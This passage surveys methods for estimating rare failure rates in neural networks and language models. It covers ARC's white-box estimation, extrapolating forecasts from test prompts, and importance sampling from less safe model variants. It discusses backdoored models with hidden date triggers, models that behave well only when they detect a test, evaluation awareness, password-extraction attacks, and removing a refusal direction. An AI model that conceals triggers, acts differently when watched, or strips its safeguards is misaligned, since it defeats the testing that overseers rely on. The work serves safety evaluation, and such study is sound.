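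The true probabilities are uncertain too, because they are measured by sampling. A token with $p = 10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that the estimation methods' errors varied much more than this, so sampling noise does not explain the methods' ranking, but it affects scores for the rarest tokens.

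GA-AMLS still treats the rescaled activations as independent when it fits their distribution. On hexadecimal digits, some of its estimates were far too low because the fitted tails were wrong. The method may also find activations that no text could produce. A positive estimate from GA-AMLS or QLD therefore does not prove that a failure exists, whereas importance sampling returns a positive estimate only after finding an input that fails.

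### Triggers that a search may never find

The Alignment Research Center is still looking for *white-box estimates*, which use a network's weights and activations as well as its outputs. The main reason is that importance sampling can't work if the search never finds a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but because the hashes behave like random strings, we can estimate the probability of a particular one as $2^{-256}$.

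Hilton's *Low probability estimation* describes a more worrying case, in which a model checks every input for evidence of the current year. It behaves normally until it judges the year is 2032, and then does something harmful. Random samples of today's text will not trigger the failure. A tester could change the dates on newspaper articles, but the model might spot other details that don't fit the new date and treat the article as a test.

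Hilton suggests that the tester randomise the details instead, such as the name of the president. This wide distribution may include an article that would convince the model, even if the tester never draws it. A white-box method might reveal that three neurons each check one detail and that the harmful behaviour starts when all three are active.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how much such knowledge could help. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with probability $10^{-6}$, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Around 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly, while observing the failure itself would take about $10^{18}$ samples. This calculation holds only if the conditions are independent. If the same articles satisfy all three, the failure rate is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher.

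A white-box estimate could be useful even if it is inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a model will occasionally fail to detect a test and misbehave. A harmless model would hardly ever take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complex. The estimate therefore only has to be accurate enough to tell the two models apart.

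A developer could also train the model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on failures that a search has already found. Training against a white-box estimate could in principle make undiscovered failures less likely too. But cryptography implies that nobody can efficiently find certain planted triggers, so Hilton expects that an estimator may need advice identifying them.

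### Why it is hard to match random sampling

*Competing with sampling* proposes a general standard for white-box methods, which the center calls the *matching sampling principle*. Random sampling with $N$ inputs estimates a network's average output with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output. The principle states that for every network there is an explanation, about as long as the network's list of parameters, that allows a white-box estimator to do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. The estimator uses the explanation as data, and people may not be able to understand it.

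Matching the accuracy of random sampling is harder than sampling's poor performance on rare failures may suggest, because sampling has this accuracy for every network, and the tester never has to know why the network behaves as it does. If 100 random inputs all give an output of 1, a tester who relies on sampling will estimate the average as 1. The center does not allow its estimator to generalise like this. Suppose there are $2^n$ possible inputs and the explanation gives no reason to expect any output but 0. After checking the same 100 inputs, the estimator should return only $100/2^n$, and it can't return 1 until it has an explanation of why the other inputs also give 1.

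Dependence between conditions can be easy to miss. For example, a circuit with random input bits might output 1 when two conditions hold: $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives an average output of 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because both conditions use $x_2$. Random sampling accounts for the shared bit automatically, but a white-box estimator has to identify it.

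*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar problem with methods that model one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed will treat the answers as independent coin flips and estimate that they agree half the time.

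Sometimes there may be no structure left to find. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random cases and the estimator has time to check only 512, it can do only slightly better than sampling. The center therefore aims to match sampling in general and hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure. It also requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

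The principle is still a conjecture. The center also has not formally defined the kind of reasoning it allows, although its researchers say they can usually agree on whether an algorithm qualifies.

### Random networks without random samples

A network with random weights is a natural place to start because it has no learned structure to explain. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied such networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, with every unit in a layer of width $n$ connected to every unit in the next. The task is to estimate a network's average output, given its weights, when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

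Their method, *cumulant propagation*, carries a summary of the distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution.

Each layer first forms weighted sums of its inputs. The cumulants of these sums follow exactly from the cumulants of the inputs. The layer then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average after ReLU is about $0.40\sigma$. The computer can calculate this average for every unit and then use the next layer's weights to find the means of that layer's sums. After the first layer, however, the sums are only approximately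 normal. The higher-order cumulants correct for this, and Wu and colleagues approximate the effect of these cumulants with polynomials. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its mean squared error falls like $1/n^K$ as the network's width $n$ grows.

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth, the best version of the method is faster than random sampling at the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to $n$. The proof assumes that the nonlinear functions are polynomials and the required error is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions did around 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

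These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise it for real hardware.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to estimate the probability that a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. At probabilities around $2 \times 10^{-6}$, their relative error was below 30%. The formula for random sampling gives a relative error of about 1,000% for 5,695 samples. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every other method they tested until the probability fell to around $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

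None of these guarantees covers trained networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method cannot identify which ones to track. The center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the missing step being to update the explanation as training changes the weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

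Even for random networks, many cases remain unsolved. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center to improve the estimates, says the current methods break down as networks get deeper. According to the center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the later rounds will offer at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Which inputs the estimate covers

Even a perfect white-box estimate would only give the failure rate under one input distribution. *Competing with sampling* begins with a plan in which an adversary keeps adjusting this distribution to make failures more common, while the developer trains the model to avoid them. But its formal principle fixes the inputs as uniformly random bits, and the theorems for random networks fix them as normally distributed numbers, so neither includes the adversary.

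An estimate over such a naive distribution is weak evidence of how a system will behave on the different inputs it receives in use. Someone who plants a trigger may know about a difference between test inputs and real ones that the tester does not. Suppose a system's sensors report four significant figures in use but only three during testing. If the trigger depends on the fourth figure, the failure rate under the test distribution can be exactly zero, and even a perfect estimator will then return zero.

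The center anticipated parts of this objection. *Competing with sampling* points out that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, so the tester can treat the generator and the network as one larger network with random inputs. The theory then covers realistic inputs, but the tester still has to build a generator that produces the inputs the system will encounter.

The center also wants to allow distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, a model might fail only when it sees the factors of a number too large for the developer to factor. Hilton suggests that a tester who can't produce such an input could still describe it by a property, like a hash that begins with a long string of zeros.

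An audience member asked Hilton why an ordinary distribution should be representative of an adversarial one. He replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since testers must always think of plausible situations. White-box estimation would make this easier, because the tester would need only a distribution that includes the trigger with some small probability, not the trigger itself.

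*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* had already acknowledged that this would not catch every case. If a model has learned that it will encounter an input that the testers don't know about or can't produce, their estimate may miss the failure entirely. The center hopes to solve this by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, but has not yet shown how.

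## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small set of prompts

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before users send it billions a day. White-box methods cannot yet estimate failure rates for the large language models people use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach that combines random sampling with extrapolation. They measured how close each test prompt came to causing a failure, then used the highest values to predict the worst result among up to about a thousand times as many prompts.

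### More information than a pass or fail

Language models usually sample each token from probabilities they compute, so a model may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply on the tenth. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 random prompts safely, so a count of failures cannot distinguish them. If the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-4}$ for one and $10^{-30}$ for the other, the first is much closer to failing. The probabilities also show how quickly the risk rises from ordinary prompts to the most dangerous ones in the sample.

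When the behaviour is a particular sentence, the tester can calculate its probability from a single run of the model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. When many different answers count as failures, the tester has to sample repeatedly or use an estimate that takes less computation, such as the one in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

### Extending a line

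Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Take the ten highest scores among the $m$ test prompts. Treat the $i$-th highest as a score that a fraction $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts exceed.
2. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$.
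3. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so $-\ln p_n$ shrinks like a power of $n$. In the following made-up example, $a = -3.32$ and $b = -14.3$.

| Rarity | Score $\psi$ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
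| 1 prompt in 100 | −2.91 | $10^{-8}$ | 1,000 test prompts |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | $10^{-4}$ | 1,000 test prompts |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | $10^{-2}$ | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | $10^{-1}$ | forecast |

Each time prompts become ten times rarer, the score rises by 0.69 and the exponent halves. If the line is right, a test with one answer to each of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 0.6% chance of showing at least one failure. With 100,000 prompts, that chance rises to about 43%. Even the worst of those prompts will probably fail only about one time in ten.

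The line comes from *extreme value theory*, which studies the largest values in big samples. Under its central theorem, if the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws settles into a fixed shape after rescaling, that shape must be one of three. One, the Gumbel distribution, arises for many distributions whose tails fall roughly exponentially. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores have tails of this kind. They argue by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls as a power of the computation used, and drawing more prompts is a little like searching harder for a bad one.

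Even if this is correct, the tail need not be straight. The maximum of many normal variables also approaches the Gumbel shape, but one normal variable in 100 exceeds 2.33, one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, and one in 100,000 exceeds 4.26. A straight line through the first two values, plotted against the logarithm of the frequency, predicts 4.62 for the third. Numerical analysts made a similar mistake when they guessed the tail of the growth factor from its beginning, so the method needs testing at the sizes where people will use it.

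### How accurate the forecasts were

The first tests concerned harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit that information. Jones and colleagues removed prompts that already contained a key word from the answer, then measured the elicitation probabilities on two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results.

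The second set of tests used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to act as a medical or sales assistant, for example. The model answered 107 multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or make copies elsewhere of important data, such as its own weights.

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the most dangerous ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

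| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

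An error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, is small relative to the range of true values, which ran from nearly 1 to around $10^{-40}$. Forecasts also improved with more test prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports that 86% of forecasts extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The baseline underestimated the highest probability for harmful information in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more worrying for a developer than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

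For misaligned choices, a forecast matters most on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. The line's advantage was smaller on those questions, with an average absolute error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the baseline.

Most of the harmful-information tests counted only one exact sentence, or one key word within it, as a failure. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any answer that contained the key word. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst test prompt would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten, or a factor of 3. When no test prompt had a failure rate above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

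The forecasts can also guide an adversarial search. With a fixed budget, a tester could generate many attack prompts with a cheaper model or fewer with a more expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100.

The longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked against generated prompts was from 100 to 90,000, nearly three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work there too, but they could not check, because measuring the true answer would take about a billion prompts.

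### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why such forecasts go wrong. They split the error into three main terms and a remainder:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual highest score} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}.$$

The *rank term* $T$ is noise from using so few scores, and it usually pushes the forecast up. With 1,000 test prompts, the method assumes that 1 prompt in 1,001 exceeds the highest score, but averaging the logarithm of that score's true rarity gives about 1 in 1,800. For the tenth-highest score, the method assumes 1 in 100, close to the 1 in 105 given by the same averaging. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too fast.

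In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 44 prompts to 891. At these sizes, even if the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast would be right for about 2.7 times as many deployment prompts. The random error is much larger, and makes a typical forecast as far off as if the tester had the number of deployment prompts wrong by a factor of about 25.

The *curvature term* $C$ appears when the tail is not straight. The forecast is too high if the tail falls faster than an exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and too low if it falls more slowly.

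The *occupancy term* $G$ is the most dangerous, because it always makes the forecast lower. It arises when the test misses a rare kind of prompt with a high failure probability. If such prompts make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, the chance that $m$ test prompts contain none while $n$ deployment prompts contain at least one is approximately

$$e^{-m\varepsilon}\left(1-e^{-n\varepsilon}\right).$$

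Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while 100,000 deployment prompts will almost certainly contain several. The forecast in the made-up example would still be 10%. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of drawing the trick at least once. Fitting the line better would not help, since ordinary prompts may contain no information about the trick.

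A conference version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, says that forecasts typically over-predict, which is the safer direction. The revised paper gives less reason to rely on over-prediction. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend with model size.

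These are the worst cases, from a very small test set. The direction of the error can also change with the size of the test set. For a similar offensive-word score on one model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest value among ten times as many prompts as in the test set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that the method includes a safety margin.

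### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. At each training step, the computer randomly divides a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. It fits the line to the test set and adjusts the model to reduce the *forecastability loss*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\left(\hat\psi_j - \psi_j\right)^2.$$

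Here $\psi_j$ is the $j$-th highest score in the deployment set and $\hat\psi_j$ is its forecast. The sum covers only scores too rare to appear in the test set, and the weights $w_j$ give equal importance to every tenfold increase in deployment size.

A model could reduce this loss by failing on everything, since its failures would then be easy to predict. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore discards any part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

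The first experiment was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The system prompt contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and the user prompts are attempts to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the optimised attack, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not trained on, forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep the password secret and correcting the forecast afterwards each reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

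The second experiment used a simulated agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and the score measured how much worse the agent's route was than the best possible one. Forecastability training had no clear advantage by itself. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training to improve the agent's results. When a correction to the forecast was added to each, the factors were 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training.

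In both experiments, the training data included the rare kind of input. The model saw optimised attacks on other passwords, and the agent saw other layouts with many traps. The results show that training can make a known kind of failure more predictable on new examples. They don't show that training does this for a trick nobody has thought of, which would be missing from both the training data and the simulated deployment set.

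Experiments on real prompts also showed that an improved forecast can be misleading. In the first training runs on toxic prompts, the forecasts became more accurate, but when Schwarzer and Niekum checked some of the trained models, most replies were asterisks. Training that limited how far the scores could move reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

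Training on a score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model trained on it could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

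### Whether test prompts match real ones

Jones and colleagues' forecasts all assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true by design in their experiments, because the same model wrote both sets. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also reports reliable forecasts, but from a random split of 7,725 prompts, which were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. Almost every question would appear on both sides of such a split, so the test prompts were unlikely to miss a whole kind of prompt.

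Schwarzer and Niekum tested a mismatch between test and deployment prompts in the password game. They drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, which means the typical error rose from about 1.8 powers of ten to 3.7. Forecastability training still helped as much as before, but only because it used samples of the real deployment prompts.

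They also prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases, because a few extreme prompts hardly affect those measures. A tester can compensate if the difference in the tail has a known limit. For example, if prompts above any high score are at most ten times as common in use as in testing, the tester can make the forecast for $10n$ prompts instead of $n$. In the made-up example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 10% to 32%. But no multiplier is large enough if the test distribution leaves out a kind of prompt entirely.

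Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past conversations or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people start using models in new ways. Updating the forecast during deployment, with the latest prompts as the test set, would partly solve this.

Matching the prompts may not be enough if the model can distinguish a test from real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better in tests, the measured elicitation probabilities will be too low, and the forecast from the line fitted to them will have the same error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for an earlier model, cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it together with the findings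 on evaluation awareness.

### Ordinary and adversarial users

A developer can also model the mixture of users explicitly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, assume that a fraction $\eta$ of users are attackers and that ordinary users cause practically no violations. The chance of a violation in a given turn of conversation is then approximately

$$P(\text{violation}) \approx \eta \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{attack}).$$

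If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and attacks succeed 10% of the time, there will be about one violation per 10,000 turns. Wang and colleagues see this approach as complementary to that of Jones and colleagues, who extrapolate to more prompts without separating attackers from other users.

SCARCE estimates the probability with multilevel splitting, but learns the score from examples of safe and unsafe answers. It feeds each answer to Llama Guard, a model that judges whether text is safe, and uses that model's activations to measure how close the answer is to a violation. The threshold on this score does not exactly match the judge's verdicts, so the method multiplies its estimate by a correction factor based on labelled examples.

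Wang and colleagues tested the method on attacks in which one language model repeatedly rewrites its request to another. For attacker fractions from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

This experiment provides little evidence about finding unknown failures. Attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and violations were rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied that rate by a small $\eta$. A tester could measure the success rate with a few thousand random attacks and multiply it by $\eta$, which is how Wang and colleagues obtained the reference values.

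The mixture is still useful for designing a test. At $\eta = 0.1\%$, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about one attack, so a tester would learn more by sampling attacks separately. The tester could then apply Jones and colleagues' method to the attacks alone and forecast failures among the 100 attacks expected in 100,000 deployment prompts.

This correction requires knowing both the kind of attack and how common it is. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack without updating the correction, the error rose to about 42%. With new labelled examples, it fell to 2.9%. The value of $\eta$ is an assumption throughout, and if attackers are ten times as common as the developer assumes, the estimated violation rate will be a tenth of the true rate.

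## Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A language model evaluation usually involves two random draws. The tester draws a prompt $x$, and the model then samples an answer to it, token by token. The elicitation probability $p(x)$ is the probability that the answer to $x$ is a failure, and the overall failure rate is the average of $p(x)$ over the prompts. Forecasts across prompts, such as those of Jones and colleagues, concern the draw of the prompt, but they start from each prompt's $p(x)$.

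Suppose a tester can afford $N$ answers and collects $k$ answers to each of $N/k$ random prompts. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then

$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{Var}[p(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big]}{N},$$

which is smallest when $k = 1$. If new prompts are easy to obtain, one answer per prompt is therefore the best way to measure the overall rate. But it says very little about $p(x)$ for any particular prompt.

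If a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers on average, a tester who samples one answer has a 99.99% chance of seeing no failure. That chance is 99% with 100 answers, 90% with 1,000, and 37% with 10,000. But if users send the prompt a million times a day, the model will fail about 100 times a day.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, collected 5 answers to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and then 150 new answers to each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

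Angell, Singhal and colleagues found a larger effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, none worded to get around safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token and 10,000 answers by sampling at random. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

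| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 it failed on more.

The last column may be too high because another language model judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that produces only harmless answers still has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged as harmful in 10,000 tries. A judge that is accurate enough to assess single answers may therefore be unreliable for detecting very rare harmful ones.

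### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Random sampling needs about a million answers to measure an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ to within 10%, and it needs them again for every prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They draw answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from an unsafe version of the model, $Q$, and reweight them to estimate how often the original model, $P$, would fail:

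$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad y_i \sim Q(\cdot \mid x).$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability $10^{-4}$ and the unsafe one with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 answers from the unsafe model, about 200 are harmful. Their average weight is 0.0005, so the estimate is $200 \times 0.0005 / 1{,}000 = 10^{-4}$.

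To make the unsafe model, Angell and colleagues run the original on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and average its activations over each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. Removing some of the activations' component along this direction makes the model refuse less often, and the tester can choose how much to remove.

Two further settings keep the unsafe model close to the original. The tester can blend the two models' token probabilities, or use the unsafe model only for the first few tokens and let the original finish the answer. Angell and colleagues choose one combination of all three settings by testing many on a tenth of the requests, then use it for every request.

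With 1,000 answers per request, most of their estimates were close to those from 10,000 random answers. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers for the same accuracy, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. They also tested two models on 20 leading questions for each of two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. Importance sampling helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

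The evidence is weaker for rare failures. A request with $p(x) = 10^{-4}$ produces only one failure in 10,000 random answers on average, so the reference value is very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures among the 10,000. These experiments cannot check the much smaller estimates that the method sometimes returns, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4.

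### When the weights become unstable

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of such an estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right).$$

The first part depends only on $r$, the probability that the unsafe model fails. The second depends on $D$, which measures how much the unsafe model's failures differ from the original's. If the unsafe model produces every kind of failure in the same proportions as the original, $D$ is zero. With $r = 0.2$ and 1,000 answers, the relative error is about 6% when $D = 0$ and 23% when $D = 10$.

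Making the model more unsafe increases $r$ but usually increases $D$ too. Long answers increase $D$ further, because each token adds another factor to the weight. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 200 tokens, $D$ is about 6. If the standard deviation is 0.2, $D$ is about 3,000, and the relative error from 1,000 answers is about 390%. Random sampling would have a slightly smaller error, 316%, at $p(x) = 10^{-4}$.

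Switching back to the original model after a few tokens helps because every later factor in the weight is then exactly 1. Blending in the original model limits the remaining factors. If it contributes half of each token's probability, no factor can exceed 2, so ten such tokens give a weight of at most 1,024.

If the less safe model almost never produces one kind of failure, the estimate may be too low without the tester noticing, as with the predictor for the humanoid. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports a case from a coding task, in which the tested model wrote insecure code in about 1.2 of every 10,000 answers. None of the insecure programs in the reference sample appeared among the less safe model's failures, and reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low. The 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the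 true rate, so it didn't reveal the error either.

### Training the unsafe model

Angell and colleagues tune their unsafe model using examples of the failure, which are hard to find when the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to fail. They reward the copy for a quantity related to the failure, such as the probability of a forbidden word at each step, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. They strengthen the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

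Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly with events in which a particular token appears somewhere in the answer. A model computes the probability of every possible next token, so they could measure the true rates accurately even when the token never appeared. This let them check estimates down to $10^{-9}$, far below what Angell and colleagues could verify. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was over 800 times more efficient than random sampling, with training included.

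The training saves computation only when the event is very rare. For three common words in a given order, with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times more computation than random sampling. At a probability of about one in a million, it was 35 times more efficient. Yang and colleagues want to measure the risks of agents that run code and delete files, but they have not yet tested any such agents. To find harmful series of actions, the method would also need a training signal that is much harder to define than the probability of a word.

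### Markov chains

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a Markov chain method from statistical physics instead of building an unsafe model. The method uses a random walk like the one Driscoll and Maki used on matrices. Each answer $y$ has a score $\phi(y)$, and they sample from a distribution proportional to $e^{b\phi(y)}P(y)$, in which a larger bias $b$ makes high-scoring answers more likely.

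At each step, the computer cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always accepts the new answer if its score $\phi$ is higher, and otherwise accepts it with probability $e^{b(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})}$, where $b$ is the bias. In an example from Dorman and colleagues' conference slides, the current answer "blue, radiant and dazzling" scores 2.26 for complexity, and the proposed "blue, radiant and cloudy" scores 0.91. With a bias of 0.1, the computer accepts the change with probability 0.87.

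Dorman and colleagues increased the bias in ten stages and discarded stages in which parallel chains disagreed too much. They then used a method from computational chemistry to combine the samples from the remaining stages into one estimate of the original distribution. The tester doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities, but must be able to make the model continue a partial answer.

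The slides report probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ from about a million samples, a $10^8$-fold improvement over direct sampling. The conference page for *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* lists 8 million generated answers, which would make the improvement closer to $10^7$. The experiment used one prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest and TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The two quantities studied were how hard the text was to read and the probability the model assigned to its own answer, neither of which measures harm.

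Nobody has checked the smallest probabilities directly, since that would take more than $10^{14}$ answers. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly their own size, but the researchers think these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. Surprisingly, many of the texts rated hardest to read were long repetitions, such as a character named "Trurururu", rather than sophisticated prose. This happened because the readability formula treats long words as difficult.

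Like multilevel splitting, the chain needs a score that rises gradually. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that testers would need a smoother substitute for yes-or-no harms. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their single-token events, it found no failures for events rarer than about $10^{-5}$, even with 38% more computation than their own method used.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

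Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to the original model. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, and mix the logits of the two:

$$\text{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha \cdot \text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{logits}_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

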